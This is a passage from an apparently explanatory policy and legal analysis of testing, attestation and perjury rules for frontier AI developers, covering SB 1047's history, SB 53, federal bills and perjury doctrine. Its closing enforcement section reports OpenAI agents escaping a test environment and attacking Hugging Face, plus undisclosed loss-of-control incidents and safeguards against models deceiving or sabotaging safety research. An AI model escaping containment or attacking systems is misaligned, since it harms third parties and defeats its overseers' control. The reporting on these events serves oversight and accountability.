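The FRONTIER Act relies on private evaluators instead. Its backers include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who released a revision on 19 November. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the July version would require frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, as the state laws do, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. If those rules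 specified which dangers developers had to assess and how, Larch could no longer rely on a hundred questions of its own choosing.

The heaviest duties in the July version apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than whether the company followed its own framework, and two competent evaluators could easily disagree.

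The Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would have required such verification for every large developer at least every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also proposed a separate voluntary testing programme.

Anthropic's draft bill would require testing and also rely on private evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says these evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each developer and its models. OpenAI favoured stronger controls in 2023, when it advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS.

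### Who could stop a release?

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let the government intervene when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but they differ on who has to go to court. Neither would make developers wait for permission.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary finding. A 90-day final order would require a written finding, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the courts. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. before suspending a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one.

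If the Secretary acts on a false alarm, the developer loses weeks of business before it can show that the alarm was false. But if the department must first convince a judge, a dangerous model may stay in use during the case. The second error is worse when the feared harm is an epidemic, because nobody can compensate the dead. Supporters of Anthropic's approach can reply that officials who can act without a judge might punish a company they dislike, and that judges can issue urgent orders when the evidence is good.

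In September, Senate negotiators were considering a broader power for the government to block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no text by 14 September.

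Several of these proposals would also override state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and its summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on the same subjects.

### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities in Congress in November 2026, while Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), written on 18 November, expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

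Some ideas awaiting the new Congress concern testing. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposes a process, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to test and verify AI models. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 as a California state senator and has won a seat in the House, wants independently verified safety standards and fines for companies that violate them.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a federal safety agency. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. A perjury clause would also put individuals at risk of prosecution, but for making false statements about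 a model.

The table sets out the main laws and proposals as they stood in late 2026. The FRONTIER Act row describes the July version.

| Law or proposal | Duty to test | Who tests | Form of the statement | Power to stop release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** (in force) | Only as the developer's own framework promises | Developer | Public report by release; confidential summaries on internal use | None |
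| **New York RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Same as California | Developer | Same as California, plus registration | None on safety grounds |
| **Illinois SB 315** (in stages, 2027–2028) | Same as California | Developer; an auditor checks compliance | Same as New York, plus a signed audit report | None on safety grounds |
| **EU AI Act, Article 55** (in force) | Yes | Developer | Report to the AI Office under the code of practice | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
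| **CAISI agreements and June 2026 order** | No, voluntary | Government | None required by law | None |
| **AI Risk Evaluation Act** (bill) | Yes | Department of Energy programme | Information for the department | Yes, if the developer does not take part |
| **FRONTIER Act** (bill) | Through a framework that meets federal minimums | Developer; private verifiers assess the largest | Public report, audit report | Emergency order by the Secretary of Commerce |
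| **American AI Security Act** (bill) | Yes | NSA | Information on training, tests and deployment plans | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline |
| **Senate draft** | Under negotiation | Under negotiation | No text published by mid-September | Yes, with a challenge in court |
| **Anthropic's draft bill** | Yes | Developer; outside evaluators review | Public safety plan and model reports | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
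| **Jayapal's framework** (not introduced) | Yes | Tests in government facilities | Quarterly certification under penalty of perjury | Federal charters modelled on those of banks |

### Who signs?

None of the three state laws names a person who must sign for a developer's test results. SB 53 does not contain the words "perjury", "oath" or "certify". "Attests" appears once, in an electronic stamp the state's Legislative Counsel uses to vouch that nobody has altered the official file. The New York amendment contains none of these words.

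The AI provisions of the Illinois law require the lead auditor, rather than the developer, to sign the yearly audit report, "certifying the results of the audit". Those results are findings about whether the developer followed the law, and the auditor certifies them without an oath.

The state laws therefore require no sworn statement of test results. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office doesn't mention one either, though it may leave out details of the bill. Of the federal proposals, only Jayapal's framework clearly requires one.

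Registration statements in New York and Illinois must list three contacts for each large developer, which is the closest the state laws come to naming a responsible person. The contacts answer questions from the government but do not vouch for a model's safety.

New York might be able to require an oath without passing another law. DIGIT decides the form and required contents of the registration statement, and it may consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could try to use these powers to make a named officer declare, under penalty of perjury, that the company's published test results are accurate. A developer would probably object that the legislature authorised the office to collect information, not to expose individual officers to prosecution.

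## How did the perjury clause enter and leave California's SB 1047?

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 with a perjury clause on 7 February 2024 and removed the clause by amendment in mid-August. At first, the bill required a developer to swear only to its reasons for claiming that a model was too weak to need most of the bill's rules. From 16 April, it also required a senior officer to swear every year that the company was complying with the bill. Critics portrayed the clause as a threat to jail people who failed to prove their models safe. The bill did not require such proof, but the oath of compliance was closer to an oath about safety than its defenders admitted.

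### An oath for claiming an exemption

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or likely to perform about as well as those. Before training one, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

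A developer that made this determination was exempt from most of the bill's requirements. It did not need a way to shut the model down completely, or a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. In exchange, it had to send a certification under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, giving the basis for its conclusion. This was sensible because the state would no longer be watching the model closely, and the penalty would discourage developers from inventing their reasons.

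A developer that could not make the determination had to follow the full rules and certify each year that it had done so. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign this certification, but not under penalty of perjury. In the February version of the bill, the only sworn document was the one for models that were supposed to be harmless. The bill required "the developer", meaning the company, to submit that document but did not say who had to sign it, which left unclear whom a prosecutor could charge over a lie.

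The determination was hard to make with confidence because the developer had to make it before the model existed. The developer also had to leave a safety margin and allow for later changes to the model, including fine-tuning by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities. The bill offered a shortcut for models that would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a smaller model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, but a developer that used it still had to swear to the basis for its prediction.

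Suppose Larch swears in March that its next model will score lower than an older, plainly harmless one, but the model finished in June scores higher. Larch was honest, but it may have skipped required duties. The original bill had no provision for such errors, but one had been added by 20 March, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis written for the bill's first hearing. A developer that made a good-faith error would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full requirements.

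The committee's analysis also shows that the oath was easy to misread. It says developers would certify the determination itself under penalty of perjury, but under the bill they would swear to the *basis* for it. Larch could truthfully swear that it had relied on certain benchmark scores and still be wrong that the model was harmless.

### The oath spreads to compliance

The 8 April version of SB 1047 did not require developers to make their annual certification under penalty of perjury. Legislators added that requirement on 16 April (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). They also added it to the certification due after training, in which a developer claiming the exemption had to set out its test methods and results. The amended text gives no reason for the changes.

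The same amendments renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and made seeking one optional. The new name was more accurate because it described the developer's reduced duties without implying that anyone had established that the model was safe.

From then on, the bill required the chief technology officer of any company without an exemption to swear each year to "compliance with the requirements of this section". Many of these requirements were matters of fact that an investigator could check, such as whether the company had sent the state a copy of its safety protocol.

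Other requirements were matters of judgement. A developer could not release a model if there was still an "unreasonable risk" that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a catastrophe. It also had to take any other measures "reasonably necessary" to manage the danger. An officer who swore that Larch had complied was therefore also swearing that Larch had not released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which is close to swearing that the model was safe enough to release.

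But the certification also had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent harm. Requiring officers to explain how their safeguards might fail would make little sense if the certification were meant to guarantee safety. An officer could have truthfully sworn that the model was dangerous and the safeguards imperfect.

By 5 June, the certification after training had become broader, and this was the closest SB 1047 came to requiring sworn test results. According to the California Legislature's text of that date, the developer had to file the certification within 30 days after putting the model into wide use, whether or not the exemption applied. If Larch's model had scored 35 on its nerve-agent questions, Larch could not have claimed the exemption but would still have had to swear to the score and how it obtained it.

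### How sure did the signer have to be?

The June amendments also relaxed the standard for the exemption. A developer previously had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, but now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have one and would not come close to having one. The bill specified that "reasonable assurance" did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

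An honest officer was unlikely to be convicted under either standard, but the wording affected how risky it felt to sign. For example, a week before the filing, an engineer at Larch might email the officer, "I can't rule out that somebody fine-tunes this into a competent chemist." Under the older wording, a prosecutor could present the email as proof that she knew the possibility remained open, but under the newer wording it would look more like the ordinary doubt any careful engineer might have about a model that is probably harmless.

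The civil risk was greater. An exemption was invalid if the developer had overlooked a "reasonably foreseeable" danger or weakness in its tests. A weakness counted as foreseeable if any other developer of a comparable model had already identified it. The bill did not require the other developer to have published it, so Larch could apparently have lost its exemption over a flaw that a rival had kept to itself. The civil penalty for a first violation was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. Since the June text covered only models for which that cost exceeded $100 million, the maximum was always more than $10 million. But the company would have paid this penalty, and nobody would have gone to prison for missing the flaw.

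The exemption did not last much longer. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that the Assembly's privacy committee had scheduled a hearing for 18 June. In its analysis, the committee proposed eliminating the exemption and requiring third-party audits from 2028. A new version of the bill followed on 20 June, one of twelve listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). A later digest on Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation, describes the 2028 audits and a certification of compliance, still under penalty of perjury. With the exemption gone, developers would no longer have to swear to their basis for claiming it.

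| Text of 2024 | What the developer or its officer swore | Sent to | Standard for the model's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 February** | Only the basis of a positive safety determination made before training | Frontier Model Division | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
| **16 April** | Basis of an exemption; certification after training, with test methods and results; annual certification of compliance | Frontier Model Division | Same |
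| **5 June** | Same, but the certification after training is due with or without an exemption | Frontier Model Division | "Reasonable assurance" |
| **Summer, after the exemption was gone** | Certification of compliance | Frontier Model Division | "Reasonable assurance" |
| **After the August amendments** | Nothing; an officer signs an unsworn annual statement of compliance | Attorney General | "Reasonable care" |

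### The dispute over jail

Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, spread the warning that the bill could put software developers in jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The quotation comes from Brookings' commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto. The commentary also cites an unnamed critic who claimed that the Frontier Model Division could jail people "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

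In a single letter, Wiener answered both Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill even more vocally. He wrote that "good faith mistakes are not perjury," and that neither were harms caused by a model or wrong predictions about its performance. Brookings agreed with him on the law, because a California court can convict someone of perjury only if they willfully stated as true something they knew was false.

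The word "developer" may have added to the confusion. It usually means a programmer, so Y Combinator's warning sounds as if it applies to anyone who writes code. In the bill, a developer was usually a company, and one of its most senior officers would have had to sign the annual oath. From June, the requirement also applied only to companies that had trained a model at a cost of more than $100 million. Few start-ups of the kind Y Combinator funds would have needed anyone to sign.

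Critics also objected that nobody could give the assurance the bill demanded. Researchers at Caltech called it "virtually impossible" to be sure that no use of a model would lead to catastrophe. Brookings replied that the bill required only reasonable assurance, and that by the time of the Caltech letter the text already said this was less than certainty. The reply is fair for the June text but less convincing for earlier versions, which required developers to "reasonably" exclude even the possibility of danger.

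A better argument against the oath is that the duties it covered were vague. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, complained to lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). He was objecting to the whole bill, but his complaint applies especially to the oath, because an officer would have had to swear that her company had taken every reasonably necessary measure when experts disagree about which measures are necessary. According to Brookings, some people also warned that an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause against a company he disliked. An investigation can seriously harm an executive even if it never leads to a charge.

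Vagueness also protects the signer, as supporters can point out, because it is hard to prove that someone knowingly lied about what was "reasonable". The oath would therefore have been weakest on the question the public cared about most, whether the company had released a dangerous model. It would have worked better for test results and simple facts about compliance.

A Brookings commentary leaves open whether criminal liability was appropriate. It suggests that deliberate lies about a safety protocol might deserve prosecution because the possible harms are so large. It also points out that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and seldom win, and that the threat often serves mainly to impress on people that they must tell the truth. If convictions are that rare, Y Combinator had little reason to fear the clause, and Wiener had less reason to expect much from it.

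The commentary refers to safety protocols "submitted under penalty of perjury" when it describes the critics' argument. In the April and June texts, the developer had to send the state a copy of its protocol, but only the certifications were sworn. An officer could have committed perjury by swearing that the company had followed its protocol when she knew it hadn't, but not by submitting a poor protocol.

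### The August amendments

Wiener removed the perjury clause in amendments dated 15 August. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three co-sponsors. "Certifications of compliance" became "statements of compliance", and the bill no longer created any new criminal liability. The statements would go to California's Attorney General, because the amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division.

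Calvin gave only a general reason for dropping the oath. He said the amendments as a whole followed talks with companies, academics and supporters of open-source AI, and aimed to address their concerns without giving up safety. He added that the new statements were consistent with existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency. An officer who lied could still have faced consequences under rules that applied to everyone.

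He gave a fuller reason for replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Models can behave in unexpected ways, and developers cannot foresee every harm. Reasonable care is also the usual standard in American negligence law, which requires the precautions a reasonable person would take. The new standard therefore concerned the developer's conduct more than the model's safety. Larch could have met it and still released a model that proved dangerous. Brookings judged that the change probably made the bill less rigorous but more predictable, since courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years.

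Anthropic asked for some of the August changes, but the evidence does not show that it asked for the removal of the perjury clause. The Brookings commentary credits the company with a different amendment, which stopped the Attorney General from suing over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, but it does not link Anthropic to the perjury change. Calvin does not name any company.

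Combined with the other amendments, the loss of the oath may have mattered more than Brookings expected. Brookings based its view on how rarely courts convict people of perjury. Suppose Larch's chief technology officer reports a score of 12, knowing it was 35, and an engineer exposes her before anyone is hurt. Under the summer version, a prosecutor could have considered a perjury charge. Under the later text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a violation of the safety rules brought a civil penalty only if it caused harm or posed an imminent risk to the public. The bill therefore no longer had its own penalty for a lie exposed before that point, though the Attorney General could have argued that the model was itself an imminent risk, asked a court for an injunction, or relied on the existing law about false documents.

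Other parts of the same text would have made lies easier to catch. The chief technology officer or someone more senior still had to sign a statement every year, and the first was due within 30 days of the model's first release or substantial internal use. The officer had to explain how they had verified compliance, identify the documents they had reviewed and the tests that supported the statement, and give contact details for any outsiders they had relied on. The 5 June version required none of these details. The company also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and annual independent audits would have begun in 2026 rather than 2028.

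An investigator could have started with the list of documents, called the outside experts and compared the test records with the statement. Removing the oath reduced the punishment for lying, but these requirements raised the chance of being caught. An officer who had signed without reading anything would have had to admit it or invent a list of documents, and an invented list is much easier to disprove than a claim about reasonable care.

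### The veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His stated concerns included which models the bill covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The final text covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and versions of those models fine-tuned at a computing cost of more than $10 million.

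Wiener dropped the perjury clause in the August amendments but kept the safety protocol, the audits and the officer's signature. The bill Newsom vetoed therefore no longer contained the clause, so his veto is not evidence that he would have rejected it. The amendments are better evidence of how the clause fared politically.

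## What would have to be proved to convict someone over a false attestation?

A prosecutor would have to prove that the officer signed a false statement, that it could have mattered to the agency receiving it, and that she knew it was false or did not believe it. Test records can often settle whether the statement was false, but her state of mind is much harder to prove. Laws that don't require an oath often require less proof of what anyone knew, though most penalties in AI laws fall on the company rather than the person who signed.

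### The elements of perjury

California's *Penal Code section 118* makes it perjury to willfully state as true, under oath or penalty of perjury, "any material matter which he or she knows to be false". Section 2015.5 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure lets a signed and dated declaration replace an oath. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), the standard jury instruction, covers both oaths and declarations.

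Section 118 applies only where state law permits a certification under penalty of perjury. If Larch's chief technology officer added the words "under penalty of perjury" to a system card on her own initiative and then lied in it, she would probably not be guilty of perjury, because no legislature had provided for the attestation.

The federal crime, in section 1621 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2024), is similar, and section 1746 of title 28 allows signed declarations in place of oaths. But the federal statute covers a signer who states something she "does not believe to be true", while California's requires that she know it is false. The federal wording therefore seems to cover an officer who attests that her model passed a test when she has no idea whether it did, because she does not believe the statement even though she does not know it is false. California reaches a similar result through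 section 125 of its Penal Code, which treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An honest but mistaken belief is a defence in both systems.

Under either system, a jury cannot convict if the only evidence that the statement was false is one witness's testimony. Suppose the officer swears that Larch's model scored 12 on the nerve-agent questions, but an engineer remembers a score of 35. The engineer's testimony alone would not be enough, but it could be if the log file supported it.

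The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could have influenced a decision. If the officer swears that her team ran the test on a Tuesday when they ran it on a Wednesday, her false statement is normally immaterial. A lie about the score would be material, and the prosecutor would not have to show that it fooled the agency.

Prosecutors could struggle to prove that a lie was capable of influencing a government decision under a law like SB 53, which gives the state no power to approve or block a release. Their best argument is that the agency decides whether to investigate, demand records or sue. A legislature could make this easier to prove by writing into the law what the agency is supposed to do with the attestation.

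### True answers that mislead

A statement can deceive its reader without being perjury. The leading case is *Bronston v. United States* (1973), which concerned Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt. A lawyer for the creditors asked Bronston, who was under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years.

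The Supreme Court unanimously threw out Bronston's conviction. It reasoned that a witness may well try to evade a question, and that the lawyer should notice and ask again. Perjury law punishes false statements, and Bronston's answer was true but incomplete.

Nobody asks a follow-up question when an officer signs a form, so whoever drafts the form has to anticipate evasive answers. For example, Larch's model scored 35 without its safeguards and 2 with them. If the form requires only "the model's score", the officer could write "2 out of 100, in the version offered to customers" and leave out the higher score. That statement is true, but a reader might take it to mean that the model has almost no knowledge of nerve agents.

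Ambiguous wording also protects the signer. If "our tests" could mean either the final round or every test since training began, a prosecutor must show that the signer meant the sense in which the statement was false.

### When an opinion can be false

Much of what a developer says about safety is opinion, such as "we believe the model is safe enough to release". In *Omnicare* (2015), a civil securities case, the Supreme Court considered how an opinion can be false. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts complied with the law. Investors sued after the federal government accused the company of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers.

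The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But a statement of opinion can be false if the speaker does not hold the opinion, or if the statement contains a false factual claim. "I believe our model is safe because it failed every weapons test" contains a factual claim about the tests, which is false if the model passed even one.

The Court also said in *Omnicare* that a sincere opinion can mislead by leaving out facts about its basis. An investor who reads that a company believes its contracts are lawful would expect someone to have looked into it, and might have a claim if the company had never consulted a lawyer. This reasoning relies on the wording of a securities statute that forbids misleading omissions. It probably would not apply to a sworn attestation, because the perjury statutes do not forbid such omissions.

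An officer could commit perjury by swearing that she believes a model is safe when she privately thinks it is dangerous. The prosecutor would need strong evidence of her private view, such as a message telling a colleague that the model is dangerous. If she sincerely believes the model is safe but does not mention that her team barely tried to elicit its abilities, her oath is misleading but probably lawful.

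### One statement, four situations

Suppose a new law requires Larch's chief technology officer to certify its biological-weapons tests under penalty of perjury, and she signs the statement "Our tests found no meaningful help with biological weapons." Whether she could be convicted over that statement depends on what she knew and when she knew it.

**She knows of a contrary result.** Larch ran two uplift trials. In one, novices with the model did three times as well as those without it, and in the other there was no difference. She read both reports and signed anyway. This is the clearest case of perjury, because the statement covers "our tests" and one of them found substantial help. Her best defence is to rely on the word "meaningful" and say she thought the first trial was a fluke, which might be true if the trial was small. An email in which she called the result "alarming" would badly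 damage that defence.

**She avoided asking.** She suspected that the first trial had gone badly and told her staff to send the report to the lawyers instead of to her. Federal courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge when a person believed that a fact was probably true and took active steps to avoid confirming it. In California, a prosecutor could also rely on section 125, because she asserted without qualification something she did not know. A conviction is possible under either law but harder to obtain, because the jury has to infer her suspicion from her conduct. Carelessness alone is not enough, so she has a good defence if she never thought to ask and believed what she signed.

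In a worse case, Larch avoids the bad news by running no trial that could produce it, and its only biology test is a quiz on school textbooks. The attested statement that the tests found no meaningful help with weapons would then be literally true, and under *Bronston* that would probably protect her even if she had planned it that way.

**The tests were poor, but she believed the results.** Larch's testers gave the model one attempt at each question and no tools. She had no training in biology and trusted them. Her statement is true because the tests found nothing, and she believed what it conveyed. She has therefore not committed perjury, even if the model is dangerous. This is probably the most common way for a safety statement to go wrong, and perjury law does not punish it.

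**The statement was true when she signed it, and later tests gave a different result.** She signs in January. In March, an outside team finds a better way to prompt the model, and novices start succeeding. Courts judge perjury by what the signer knew when she made the statement, so the March result does not make her a criminal. The January sentence also remains true, because it describes what the tests had found by then. But if she signs the same sentence again in April, knowing about the March result and that Larch's own staff have confirmed it, she is in the same position as the officer who lied. The main legal advantage of quarterly certifications like those in Jayapal's framework is that she has to sign again. Without a new signature or a duty to correct the old statement, she could stay silent about the March result.

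### False statements without an oath

Federal law already punishes unsworn lies to the government. Section 1001 of title 18 makes it a crime, usually punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction. It also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", though prosecutors generally have to show that the person had a duty to disclose it. If Larch's officer sent a false score to CAISI, she could face prosecution without having sworn to anything.

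California has no equally broad law. Knowingly filing a false "instrument" in a public office is a felony there, but that term does not obviously cover every report a company sends to the state. When Wiener dropped SB 1047's oath, Calvin pointed to existing law on false documents. That law could apply in some cases, but conviction would be less certain than under a perjury clause.

SB 53's ban on false and misleading statements, in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, also covers what large developers say about whether they follow their safety frameworks. The ban makes an exception only for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators added this exception while the bill was pending and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

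Good faith would defeat a perjury charge against the officer who trusted poor tests, but to use the exception, the company would also have to show that the statement was reasonable. If other developers routinely gave their models tools and repeated attempts, a court might find it unreasonable. Unlike perjury law, SB 53's ban on false unsworn statements also covers misleading ones, so Larch could be liable for the quiz on school textbooks.

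A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This worry is fair for interviews and blog posts, where a company can say nothing, but weaker for the transparency reports, which are compulsory. An oath that covered optional statements could make the problem worse, since the person deciding what to say would also be risking prison.

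New York's amended RAISE Act has a similar ban, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, a lead auditor who knowingly signed a false audit report would not commit perjury, because her signature is unsworn.

The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, but it has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

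Consumer-protection law also applies to claims about safety. California's Unfair Competition Law bans fraudulent business practices, and the state has to prove only that a company's statements were likely to deceive people, not that the company meant to deceive them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices nationwide, also without proving intent.

| Law | Who is liable | State of mind required | Maximum penalty |
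|---|---|---|---|
| **California perjury** | Signer | Willful, and knew the statement was false | Four years in custody |
| **Federal perjury** | Signer | Willful, and did not believe the statement | Five years in prison and a fine |
| **Section 1001** (unsworn, federal) | Signer, company or both | Knowing and willful | Usually five years in prison and a fine |
| **SB 53** | Company | None, but statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt | $1 million per violation |
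| **RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Company | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **EU AI Act** | Company | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **California Unfair Competition Law** | Company, and sometimes individuals who took part | None | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders and restitution |

The four-year maximum for perjury in California comes from the law firm Shouse Law.

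An oath would therefore add much more to state law than to federal law. In California, a named person could be convicted of a felony for a lie that SB 53 now punishes with a civil penalty on the company. Federal section 1001 already carries the same usual maximum sentence as perjury and does not require a single witness's testimony to be corroborated, so a prosecutor might well prefer to charge under that section even if the officer had sworn to the statement.

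A federal oath could still help with proof. Under section 1001, the Justice Department accepts that it must show the defendant knew lying was unlawful. An officer who signed beneath the words "under penalty of perjury" can hardly claim she didn't know. A required signature also establishes who made the statement, which is often unclear when a system card has dozens of contributors.

### Enforcement so far

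The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect, and it shows how hard an oath of compliance would be to enforce. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk. The group said this rating required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

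OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card. It also said that its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in the model, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies.

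Nathan Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. But if an OpenAI officer had sworn in February that the company was following its framework, a prosecutor seeking to convict her would have had to prove that she did not believe the company's reading. OpenAI's admission that the text was unclear would have helped her defense. A civil case under SB 53 would be easier, because a large developer that breaks its framework is liable whatever its officers believed, though the court would still have to decide what the framework meant. Nolan wrote that California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

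The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and filed the suit on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

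According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and that its testing was a public nuisance. Neither is a direct claim under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law also bans "unlawful" practices, which lets the state rely on violations of other statutes.

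The state says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. According to IBTimes UK, the 80 were cases the company itself reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. A company can leave incidents out of its public disclosures without denying them, so the difference doesn't prove a lie. The wording of an oath would matter a great deal. An officer who knew about the other incidents would commit perjury by swearing "we have had 27 incidents", but could truthfully swear "we have publicly disclosed 27 incidents".

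OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit seemed to single it out for something every major AI lab had found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

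The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each entity, the total would be $400,000. Courts can also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from them, which could cost the company far more than the penalties.

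Personal liability doesn't always depend on an oath. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. The state's attorney general wants the court to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". The claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Because the suit is civil, Altman could face financial penalties and court orders, but not prison.

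An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An open investigation does not show that any of them deceived anyone.

Investigators still need evidence of what people inside a company knew. California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its inquiry and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. If the case goes forward, the state's lawyers can question OpenAI's executives under oath in pretrial depositions and follow up on evasive answers. A knowing and material lie there would be perjury, even though no AI law requires an oath.

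## What can a developer truthfully swear about a model's safety?

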